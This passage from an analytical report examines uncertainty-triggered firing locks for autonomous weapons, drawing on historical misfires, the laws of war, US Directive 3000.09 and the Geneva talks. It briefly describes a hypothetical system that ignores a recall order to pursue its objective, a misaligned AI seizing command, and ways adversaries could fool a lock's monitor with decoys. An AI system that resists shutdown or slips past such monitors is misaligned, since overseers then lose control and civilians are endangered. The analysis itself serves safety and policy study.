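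The main account comes from a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises it. People chose the petrol station and launched the drone towards it, and onboard software then chose the exact aim point. The term "fully autonomous" in Ruberry's (2026) *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* is therefore slightly too strong.

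Investigators had small Nvidia computers from Russian drones, containing unencrypted terrain images and code that listed the kinds of object to attack. Air defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group of about six drones. They inferred from this evidence that nobody was steering and that the software was aiming at propane tanks. The code is stronger evidence than the lack of control antennas, which would not by itself prove that the software was aiming, because a drone can also follow a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out.

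The reports disagree about where that code came from. Tom's Hardware says that investigators recovered modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that the computers were in the wreckage of other Russian drones. If The Insider is right, investigators partly inferred this drone's behavior from similar drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone, but Rzeczpospolita says that this depends on the findings being confirmed. All the investigators' evidence comes from one side in the war.

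None of these accounts includes the software's scores during the final approach, so any estimate of its uncertainty is a guess. If it was searching for propane tanks and detected propane tanks, its uncertainty was probably low. Three people died because the drone failed to fly around a building, an error that a monitor of target identification would not have detected. A sensor that measured the distance to the wall might have kept the fuze safe, but the drone would still have crashed near people. Stopping the attack would have protected civilians, with the loss of one cheap drone. However, the choice of a petrol station as a target suggests that the drone's users would have had little reason to install a lock to protect civilians.

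People in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If the sheets make the image unfamiliar enough, they could raise the software's uncertainty and trip a lock. Soldiers could protect armored tanks in the same way, so a lock would also make such camouflage more useful against lawful attacks.

### When weapons did not fire

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the aircraft but did not expect an attack, because Iraq was not hostile to the United States and Iraqi aircraft often flew nearby. The ship's radar did not detect the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one only seconds before it hit. The ship's Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot incoming missiles by itself, was in standby mode.

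The Stark's crew knew roughly what the aircraft was but not what its pilot intended, so even a perfect image classifier would not have resolved the doubt. A lock would not have changed anything either, because nobody had given an order to fire. But the attack shows that holding fire can be deadly when a target that seems harmless is hostile. It also influenced later decisions. The Navy encouraged its captains to defend themselves earlier, and the Vincennes shot down an airliner less than 14 months later. A military that loses people because a lock prevented them from firing will probably loosen the lock's threshold in the same way.

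On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which then hit a US barracks and killed 28 people. This failure is a closer match for a false trip. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, explained it in 1992. After a first detection, Patriot calculated where a real missile should appear next and searched only there. If it found nothing, it treated the first detection as a false alarm. This is a sensible check, and it resembles a lock that requires a second look.

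The system stored one tenth of a second as a shortened binary number, which made each tenth about 0.000000095 seconds too short. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million tenths, the clock was off by 0.34 seconds. For an object as fast as a Scud, this moved the radar's search area by 687 metres, so the system discarded a real missile.

Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A lock that shared Patriot's clock would have made the same error, and its barrier would have stayed closed as designed. The operators also had no warning that the check was failing. A lock on a defensive weapon should therefore alert its crew whenever it blocks a shot, and its designers should test it after days of continuous use as well as after a fresh start.

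### How many outcomes would have changed

The judgements in the last column assume a lock with a reasonably good monitor, which none of these systems had.

| Case | What the system perceived | Uncertainty signal probably high? | Physical stop in time? | Cost of stopping | Would a lock have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing airliner, which the crew misread | Only if the monitor checked the crew's claim | Yes | Danger to the ship if the aircraft was hostile | Possibly |
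| Tornado, 2003 | An object that flew like a missile and did not answer IFF | Yes, if missing information counted | Yes, within about a minute | Danger to the battery if the missile was real | Probably |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A missile, according to two batteries | Probably not, because they agreed | Yes, before launch | Danger to troops if the missile was real | Probably not |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Incoming cruise missiles | Yes, if sensor faults counted | Probably | Danger to the ship and the carrier | Possibly |
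| Lohatla, 2007 | No target | No relevant signal | Yes, but only automatically | Nothing | Probably not, but an arc limit would have |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Reportedly propane tanks | Probably not | Yes, but the drone would still have crashed | One drone | Probably not |
| Stark, 1987 | An aircraft that seemed harmless | Only about the pilot's intentions | There was no shot to stop | Holding fire cost 37 lives | No |
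| Dhahran, 1991 | A detection that seemed false | Not if the monitor shared the clock | A software check had already prevented firing | Holding fire cost 28 lives | No |

A lock could plausibly have changed the outcome of three of the six wrongful attacks, though only the Tornado inquiry gives good reason to think it probably would have. In all three cases, the lock would have needed a broader monitor than most of those in the experiments described earlier, one that could detect missing information, failed sensors or a conflict between the data and the crew's beliefs. A monitor that measured only an image classifier's uncertainty might have changed none of the outcomes.

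Simpler measures could also have prevented some of these deaths. The Ministry of Defence concluded that a working encrypted IFF would have saved the Tornado, and the officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every way the device could fail. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures do not require a model to estimate its own errors, but they protect only friendly forces, not a civilian bus.

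Eight cases are too few to support a percentage, and a single case can reverse the comparison of death tolls. The six wrongful attacks killed 305 people and the two failures to fire led to 65 deaths, but 290 of the 305 were aboard Iran Air 655. Without that flight, the wrongful attacks killed 15 people, fewer than died in the failures to fire.

Publicity also determines which cases are available. Inquiries usually follow the deaths of a country's own forces, allied forces or a planeload of civilians. There may be no record when a munition destroys a farm vehicle behind enemy lines, or when an operator has doubts and rightly refuses to fire. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, but his remark does not show how often those drones chose the right target.

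Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The friendly Tornado did not respond to Patriot's identification signals, but neither did the missiles that Patriot correctly destroyed. To test whether a monitor would have told them apart, researchers would need to run it on recordings of both correct and wrong engagements without knowing which were which. The public record includes the inquiries' conclusions but not the sensor data needed for this test.

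## What the law of war and official policy require

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, has rules for attackers who are unsure about a target. The United States has not joined it, but Charles Trumbull notes in his Lieber Institute article that two of its principles bind everyone under customary law. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and proportionality forbids them to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. The protocol contains nothing about locks, though a lock could help attackers meet some of its duties.

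### Doubt, verification and suspension

Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether that person is one. Article 52(3) has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using one for military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

Under the precautions in Article 57(2), the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm is excessive.

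Trumbull reads Articles 50 and 52 as prohibiting attacks whenever there is doubt about a target's legal status. The wording of Article 52(3) is narrower, covering only doubt about how a civilian object is being used. If a munition cannot distinguish a tank from a combine harvester, the doubt is about what the object is, which fits better under the duty to verify. That duty is weaker in one respect, because it requires only feasible checks, whereas a presumption still requires holding fire if those checks fail to resolve the doubt.

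The best legal argument for fitting a lock also rests on the word "feasible". Article 57(2) requires feasible precautions when choosing weapons too. If an army had two versions of a munition, and the one with a lock hit far fewer civilians while missing an acceptable number of targets, a commander would find it hard to justify using the other near a town. The argument is mostly theoretical for now, because nobody has shown that a lock would have this effect in the field. Armed forces could also reply that feasibility depends partly on military needs, and that a high rate of false trips makes the lock impractical.

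A lock matches the duty to suspend an attack less closely. Once a munition has lost contact, nothing more can become apparent to the commander who launched it, and only an automatic stop can suspend the attack. The lock would sometimes stop an attack earlier than the law requires, because it reacts to doubt, while the duty applies once the problem is apparent. In other cases it would not stop the attack at all. If a bus pulls up beside a correctly identified tank, the attack may become unlawful while the uncertainty signal stays the same.

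These duties belong to people, and Trumbull holds that nobody can delegate them to a machine. The law judges commanders on the information they had or reasonably should have had. If a weapon has a lock, part of the legal judgement is therefore whether it was reasonable to rely on that lock in that place. A commander who knew that the lock had been tested only on a range in summer would have poor grounds for relying on it in snow. If logs from earlier missions showed that the lock had permitted attacks on buses, later commanders could not easily claim that they were unaware of the problem.

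### Can legal doubt be a number?

A lock needs a numerical threshold, but the protocol gives no figure for "doubt". A literal reading, under which any doubt rules out an attack, would set the threshold at zero, and the weapon would never fire because a statistical model is never completely certain. Trumbull rejects this reading and argues that the law requires reasonable assessments in good faith and allows combatants to act on incomplete or even faulty information.

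A rule of "more likely than not" would be far too loose. If a weapon attacked 100 objects that each had a 51 percent chance of being lawful targets, it would wrongly attack about 49 of them. The acceptable level must lie between that and certainty, and states describe it in words rather than figures. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment of the available information. The US Defense Department long denied, in its law of war manual, that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Under a 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

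*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the user of an autonomous weapon must have "reasonable certainty" about its effects in an attack and be able to limit those effects. The report came out of a joint project of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). This standard is broader than correct identification of the target, because the effects include harm to people nearby.

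The case for stating a number is the same as the earlier case for stating costs. The software will contain a value anyway, and people can challenge a value that is written down. They can also use it to check whether two units are applying the same standard.

One argument against a fixed uncertainty threshold is that what counts as "reasonable" depends on circumstances the threshold cannot anticipate, including how many civilians are nearby and whether there is time for another look. A number also doesn't show why the system is uncertain. An uncertainty of 0.08 might come from smoke or from an unfamiliar radar return. The feasible check would be a closer view in the first case and a different sensor in the second. A soldier who hesitates can usually explain why, but most of the signals described earlier give only a score.

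There is also a dispute about whether the required certainty should fall when more is at stake. Under the firing rule from decision theory, a large military benefit can compensate for almost any doubt. The protocol's proportionality rule balances military advantage against civilian harm, but the presumptions in Articles 50(1) and 52(3) contain no such balance. On that reading, the value of destroying a tank does not justify being less careful about whether the object is a tank. The law would then provide the minimum probability that the firing rule lacked, but without a figure. Britain's declaration supports the opposite view, because under it the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. A navy could cite the declaration to defend setting a looser threshold for a ship's interceptor than for a loitering munition.

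The objections are good reasons not to treat a threshold as the legal test. They are weaker against using a threshold as an outer limit, which would bar the weapon from firing above a set level of uncertainty but still require the commander to judge whether an attack below that level is lawful. The risk is that users start to treat an open lock as legal approval.

### What a high identification score leaves open

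Some objects, such as tanks, are lawful targets because of what they are. Others, such as bridges and mobile phone towers, are lawful targets only while their location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying them offers a definite military advantage. A model may correctly identify a bridge with 99 percent confidence when the last enemy convoy crossed it the day before and only civilians use it now. Because the model's confidence is high, the lock would stay open and the weapon could still fire. Trumbull points out that the gap between launch and attack makes such changes in use more likely.

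Proportionality also requires estimates of the expected civilian harm and the concrete military advantage. Trumbull describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It might find a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, or the same tank driving through a town. The identification score could be identical in both places. Designers could add a monitor that counts people near the target, which would help estimate civilian harm. Military advantage depends on the commander's plan and the state of the battle, and a munition out of contact may have no current information about either.

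Article 41 raises a similar problem. It forbids attacks on people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, including those whom the attacker should have recognised as doing so. Having no means to notice surrender is therefore a doubtful excuse. White cloth on a tank's turret might make the image slightly unusual and raise the uncertainty signal, but only by luck. The veto proposed by Galliott and Scholz addresses this duty much more directly than a lock does, because it looks specifically for signs of surrender.

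| Rule | What the attacker must do | Could an uncertainty signal help? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Partly, but civilian status often depends on conduct |
| Article 52(3) | Presume that a civilian object has no military use in case of doubt | Only if the use is visible |
| Article 57(2), verification | Do everything feasible to check that the target is military | Yes, as one check among several |
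| Article 57(2), suspension | Stop if the attack proves unlawful | Only if the problem is a wrong identification |
| Article 51(5)(b) | Avoid excessive civilian harm | No |
| Article 41 | Spare people who surrender | Only by accident |

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban the weapons or use the phrase "human in the loop". An earlier CSIS analysis, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, noted that the previous version did not ban them either and that the phrase had never appeared in departmental policy. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the "appropriate levels" wording is deliberately flexible because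 the right level varies with the weapon's surroundings. The same reasoning would lead US officials to resist a universal threshold for a lock.

The directive aims in part to reduce unintended engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Its list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, so it covers many of the errors that a lock is meant to catch. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A lock that blocked almost half of all correct attacks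 might therefore be hard to defend under the directive, even if it prevented most of the wrong ones.

An unintended engagement can happen without any misidentification. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones that a brigade sends against a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may attack some that nobody selected. The targeting model would correctly identify each object as a tank, so the lock would allow the attacks.

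The provision closest to a lock requires a weapon to complete engagements within a time, area, and other relevant constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.

In 2012 the Department of Defense required the weapon to "seek" additional input, and the current text is stricter, requiring it to "obtain" that input. Read literally, the old wording allowed a jammed munition to request input and continue unless vetoed, whereas it now has to receive permission. Scharre (2023) notes that the old text limited only the duration of an engagement, while the new one adds geographic limits and leaves room for other constraints. He also notes that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The new standard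 is weaker but more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee a weapon's behaviour.

A commander could include a maximum level of uncertainty among the operational constraints. The weapon would then have to stop or get a person's input whenever its uncertainty signal passed that level, which is how a latching lock behaves. But the directive contains no instruction to set such a constraint and does not mention uncertainty as a reason to withhold fire.

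| Part of a lock | Closest requirement in the directive | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Monitoring must identify changes in environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures | Whether the weapon checks its own reliability before each shot |
| Threshold | The under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability | The values, and whether they apply to single shots |
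| Barrier | Hardware and software need appropriate safety and anti-tamper features | Whether a software stop is enough |
| Release | The weapon must obtain operator input to continue past its constraints | What the operator has to know before approving |
| Log | Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology | Whether the weapon records every refusal |

The directive mentions physical hardware but lets designers decide which features are "appropriate" to the consequences of a failure. They could meet the requirement with a physical barrier in the firing path or with well-tested software. The directive therefore requires a weapon to stop in certain circumstances, but it doesn't require an uncertainty-triggered lock. A manufacturer that fitted one could still use it as evidence of compliance.

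Other provisions would affect how a lock works. Reviewers must confirm before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After later changes, testers must check that critical safety features have not deteriorated. A lock that refuses untested targeting models, as suggested earlier, would enforce that check but slow reprogramming somewhat.

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They need a new review if a change in algorithm, target, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures takes them substantially outside the earlier approval. For example, if developers set a munition's uncertainty threshold in open country, flying the munition over a town could require a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent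 military need.

Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if they target only equipment. The other requirements still apply, including the duty to terminate or obtain input. The exemption makes sense for defences that may have only seconds to react, but weapons with similar tasks carried out several of the best-documented mistaken engagements.

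### The 2026 memorandum and targeting doctrine

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the update was due by 3 September. There is no clear public sign of a new directive, but the Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine a few months earlier, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

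The memorandum gives some indication of what a new version would contain, since the update must be consistent with a policy that calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The same policy requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which would fit a lock. But robustness means maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended operating conditions. An uncertainty-triggered lock is designed to give up performance there, so a program office could count frequent refusals in unfamiliar surroundings as a defect.

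Another provision would affect who controls the lock, because it requires the national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system without the federal government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in the year, Arms Control Today reports, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. A lock with a threshold that the manufacturer could change remotely would probably break the new rule. A lock that the government had tested and approved should be acceptable, even if it sometimes prevented the weapon from firing. The hardware limit described earlier is compatible with the rule as long as the government sets the limit.

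Supporters and critics of the revision disagree about which barriers are unnecessary. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against shortening tests, weakening safeguards or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter tests would be especially damaging for a lock, because testers need many objects to measure the errors it misses. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI to the White House for review. Those methods could include a measure of calibration, which Manual 5000.101 does not set, but the memorandum does not specify their contents.

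The yearly review may matter more for locks than any single revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive, first issued in 2012, had never before had a fixed revision schedule. Officials could use the review to tighten the policy if field data showed that a monitor failed against a new type of decoy, or to loosen it after a lock had let a target escape.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved without announcement in April 2026, sets out how US forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg News saw the unpublished document and described it in a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions today and, in the future, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In terms of locks, the human would go from giving permission to holding a veto. It adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the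 joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions that involve AI but does not supply them. It suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to check whether information about a target is true. A lock's monitor could use such a comparison, but the result can be misleading when the sources share a weakness, as the agreement between two Patriot batteries before they shot down a Navy jet shows.

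A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which neither the 2023 directive nor the reported parts of the doctrine require. The doctrine plainly anticipates a time when that practice would no longer hold.

### The talks in Geneva

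Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2019 the treaty's expert group affirmed 11 guiding principles, which Boulanin and colleagues describe. According to these principles, existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, testing and deployment of such weapons. A lock would be one way to mitigate risk, but the principles are not binding and leave the choice of method to each state.

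In September 2026, the expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument, which are not binding by themselves. On 21 November, after a five-day review conference, the convention's members gave the group two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

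Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate" and accepted "develop" as a compromise. Most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so even a large majority cannot impose a treaty on the states that object. Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States has preferred national policies and non-binding standards, and its own policy, Directive 3000.09, leaves much to the discretion of its officials.

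States that want a treaty have also pressed for one at the UN General Assembly, where a committee approved a resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC counts 163 states that support the call. It regretted that the November conference had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. Trumbull notes that the ICRC's proposed restrictions include limits on how long such weapons operate, over what area and on what scale.

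The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable, and a lock would do little to move a weapon out of either category. A munition that targets people does so whether or not it has a lock. The effect on unpredictability is less clear. Boulanin and colleagues attribute unpredictability to the weapon's surroundings triggering an attack, so the user does not know at launch exactly what the weapon will attack, when or where. A good lock would make attacks on the wrong kind of object less likely, but the user would still not know which tank the weapon would hit or who would be next to it. The user would also not know which targets the lock would refuse, though that uncertainty is much less dangerous for civilians.

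Boulanin and colleagues divide measures for human control into limits on the weapon's use, control of its surroundings, and supervision by people. A lock fits most clearly in the first group, where they put fail-safe mechanisms and the ability to deactivate a weapon, along with limits on targets, time and area. They argue that all three kinds of measure must be combined and that new rules should concentrate on human obligations, an approach that campaigners who distrust technical fixes would also favour. Under such rules, a state could fit a lock to help meet its obligations, but it would still have to limit where the weapon flies, and a person would still have to supervise it.

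The conference's president said that the coming talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can regulate. If the group keeps to its schedule, it will finish in late 2028. Any binding protocol would still need ratification and would apply only to the states that accepted it. By then, the Pentagon will have had at least two opportunities to revise its directive.

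## The case for and against such locks

Little seems to have been published for or against uncertainty-triggered locks specifically. Most of the arguments below come from related debates about autonomous weapons, human supervision and nuclear safeguards, and some change considerably when applied to these locks.

### Reasons to want one

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues that a robot can hold fire when in doubt because it does not need to protect itself. If a drone hesitates over a figure in a doorway, its owner loses at most the drone, whereas a soldier who hesitates may die. In the firing rule, M, the loss from letting a real target pass, is therefore lower for the drone, so it should wait for a higher probability that the target is real than the soldier would.

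However, someone flying a drone from a distant base is not in danger either, so Arkin's point supports remote control as much as autonomy. It also fails for weapons that protect other people, such as a ship's interceptor or a robot that clears a building ahead of infantry. And it shows only that a weapon could hold fire, not that the people who set the threshold would want it to.

A lock is also faster than a human supervisor. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, notes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it. A monitor that produces ten estimates per second can withdraw permission in about a tenth of a second. A munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time and 25 metres in half a second. But speed helps only if the monitor detects the problem. Cummings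 also uses the half-second delay to explain why armed forces let defensive systems launch by themselves, so the delay can also justify giving machines more authority to fire.

The argument for a physical lock is that software may not stop when told to. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call this the stop button problem. In their hypothetical case, a system ordered to defend a position at all costs ignores a recall because obeying would conflict with that objective. They offer scenarios rather than experiments, but ordinary software faults are reason enough for a barrier, as the Therac accidents showed. The best counterargument is that the barrier still opens whenever the monitor permits it. An intruder who cannot bypass the barrier can try to corrupt the monitor, and a technician with access to the weapon can bridge the contacts with wire.

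Finally, a lock makes explicit the limits on when a weapon may fire without new human input. Burak Oktenli points out in a Modern War Institute article that every autonomous weapon has a "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without such input. Lawyers cannot review attacks as fast as the weapon can carry them out, but before it is in use they can examine the conditions under which it gains and loses each permission. A written uncertainty threshold would be one of those conditions.

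Reviewers could read the threshold but not the reasoning of the network that produces the signal. They would probably also have to keep the threshold secret. ARI, a US group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, warned in April 2026 that an adversary who can predict an autonomous system's behaviour can manipulate it. An enemy who knew the threshold and had captured a monitor could test decoys on the monitor until one passed. So military lawyers and perhaps legislators could examine the limits, but the public would have to accept them without seeing them.

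### Jamming as a sanctuary

If doubt stops a weapon from firing, the enemy has a reason to create doubt. Oktenli replies that letting a weapon keep full authority when its evidence is bad "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

Oktenli's reply works best on people who already consider a wrongful strike much worse than a lawful hit is good. If smoke and decoys lower the probability of a lawful target to 0.8, the firing rule values each shot by the loitering munition with C = 99, B = 1 and M = 0 at 0.8 − 0.2 × 99 = −19. Firing then does as much net harm as 19 lawful hits do good, so switching off the lock would be a terrible response to the enemy's countermeasures. But an army that considers a wrongful strike only twice as bad as a lawful hit is good gets 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and would rather fire.

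The size of the sanctuary also depends on what the monitor measures. Radio jamming can cut the data link and disturb satellite navigation, but it does not blur a camera's image. If the lock follows only the uncertainty of an image classifier, jamming alone should hardly affect it, and the enemy would need smoke, netting or a laser that dazzles the sensor. A monitor that also responds to lost links and failed sensors would catch more mistakes, and might have saved the British Tornado, but it is easier for the enemy to trip from a distance.

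### False trips in defence

False trips matter most in defence, and the Patriot record from 2003 shows how accurate a defensive lock would have to be. US units engaged nine ballistic missiles correctly and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Suppose a lock would have stopped both wrong engagements but also blocked a share f of the correct ones, and that each missile that got through would have killed m people on average. The lock would have saved lives overall only if

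9 × f × m < 3, or f < 1/(3m)

| Average deaths per missile that gets through | Highest acceptable share of correct shots blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 28, as at Dhahran in 1991 | 1.2% |

In the aircraft-recognition experiments described earlier, a threshold that let through 5 percent of unknown objects blocked 31 percent of known aircraft. A lock that performed this way would have been acceptable only if the average missile killed about one person. The average could be that low because many missiles land in empty areas, but a commander of a crowded base would not want to rely on that.

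Supporters of safeguards, including Oktenli, mostly answer by treating defence separately. ARI wants Congress to require a waiting period before autonomous attacks but would exclude defensive systems that must act without delay. This leaves the same gap as the exemption for defensive weapons in Directive 3000.09. A loud warning about failed sensors might suit a defensive system better than a hard stop. Fewer people would die because of false trips, but the warning would depend on a crew that has very little time to act on it.

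### Pressure to remove the lock

Armed forces that lose people to a false trip will want to loosen the lock. Patriot again provides an example. According to ARI, the US Army put launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown, in effect creating a barrier that required a person to take a deliberate step before any launch. Days later, a tactical director ordered the launchers back to ready status, which set off the automatic launch against the US Navy jet described earlier. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

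The safeguard lasted until the first serious alarm, and lifting it caused the launch. A lock could avoid triggering a launch this way by cancelling every pending fire decision whenever someone releases it, so that the weapon would have to identify the target again before firing. There is no equally simple technical way to keep people from releasing the lock at the first serious alarm.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, offers an explanation of which safeguards survive. The article, for the research organisation Forethought, deals with a larger danger than a wrong target. Soldiers can question a reckless order or refuse an illegal one. If autonomous systems replace them, one hack, one coup plotter or one misaligned system at the top could take control of a decisive part of an army. Torges looks to nuclear command for remedies and finds three kinds:

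- **Integrity of command** means that forces act only on genuine orders, which they can check with cryptographic codes.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one compromised point can reach.
- **Soundness of command** checks the orders themselves, for instance by requiring a second person's agreement or letting subordinates refuse unlawful orders.

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which both protect their control. They often resist soundness of command because it constrains them, but it usually needs their consent.

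A lock protects the commander's control when it blocks a shot ordered by hacked software, but it constrains the commander when it withholds fire from a target the commander wants destroyed. If Torges is right, armed forces may willingly buy the barrier and then set the threshold so high that it almost never trips. They would get protection against hackers and avoid most of the restraint.

The US military's resistance to permissive action links complicates this a little, because the links guard control over nuclear weapons. The military probably resisted them because they protected the president's control but constrained the lower-ranking officers who held the weapons. Similarly, a defence ministry might want locks that keep frontline units from firing at doubtful targets, while the units want the locks removed. A lock is therefore most likely to last if somebody senior to its users wants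 it and can find out when they override it.

If one software update can change the threshold on every munition in an army, one intruder or one frightened official can loosen every lock at once. The hardware limit proposed earlier would cap the damage. Separate authorisation for each unit would also help, though it would slow legitimate changes.

Legislators could be the senior party that keeps the lock in place. ARI's proposed waiting period would let commanders waive the rule when a mission required it, provided that Congress was notified. Lawmakers could allow a lock to be loosened on the same condition, so that any override would leave a record outside the chain of command. ARI also warns that such rules become harder to impose once a weapon is in service, because programmes gain supporters and units come to depend on them. A lock is especially hard to add later because the firing path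 has to be redesigned. Current Pentagon policy pushes the other way, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed".

### Confident errors and borrowed legitimacy

The objection best supported by the experiments is that a lock does nothing about confident errors. ARI adds an example from the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, Project Maven. The system was trained mainly on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for watching refugee movements in Ukraine until its operators added satellite images from there. ARI concludes that a targeting algorithm in a new environment will produce confident wrong outputs that neither the operator nor the system can flag in real time. This is somewhat too strong, because novelty detectors flagged some unfamiliar aircraft and ships. But they missed others, and nobody could have known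 in advance which ones they would miss.

A partial safeguard is better than none if the weapon's use stays the same. A lock that stops 70 of every 100 wrongful attacks would then spare 70 groups of people. But if the army used the weapon on about 3.3 times as many comparable missions, the number of wrongful attacks would return to its original level. A smaller increase would be enough if the lock also encouraged commanders to send the weapon into towns.

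A related objection is that a lock may legitimise weapons that critics want banned. A government could present the lock as proof that it controls the weapon, and other governments might then accept a weapon they would otherwise have opposed. Colijn and Podar make a similar argument when they criticise the draft text in the Geneva talks for placing "undue confidence" in testing and oversight. The M85 submunition provides some precedent for this worry. Its supporters defended it by pointing to a self-destruct device that proved far less reliable than they had claimed.

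Some critics would object even if the lock worked perfectly. They hold that only a person may decide to kill another person, so making the machine more accurate would not resolve their objection.

A counterargument is that countries at war are already fielding such weapons, and that more civilians would die if a useful safeguard were left out to keep the weapons looking dangerous. The strength of this argument depends on the prospects for a ban. A lock can do little to undermine a ban that the states building these weapons will never accept, but if a ban is within reach, a reassuring but imperfect safeguard could do much more harm by weakening support for it than the safeguard prevents by stopping some attacks. Governments could also require locks without accepting them as a substitute for limits on where and against whom a weapon may be used, which seems the most defensible position.

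Cummings disagrees with the critics. In the Technology and Society article, Cummings rejects a ban and calls for strict certification, in which makers must prove that a weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. Cummings thought in 2019 that computer vision was far from meeting this standard, but argued that if a weapon ever met it, armed forces would be obliged to use it. Critics of autonomous weapons can point to this argument as the path they fear, in which a safety feature leads to certification and certification creates a duty to use the weapon.

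### A person as the fail-safe

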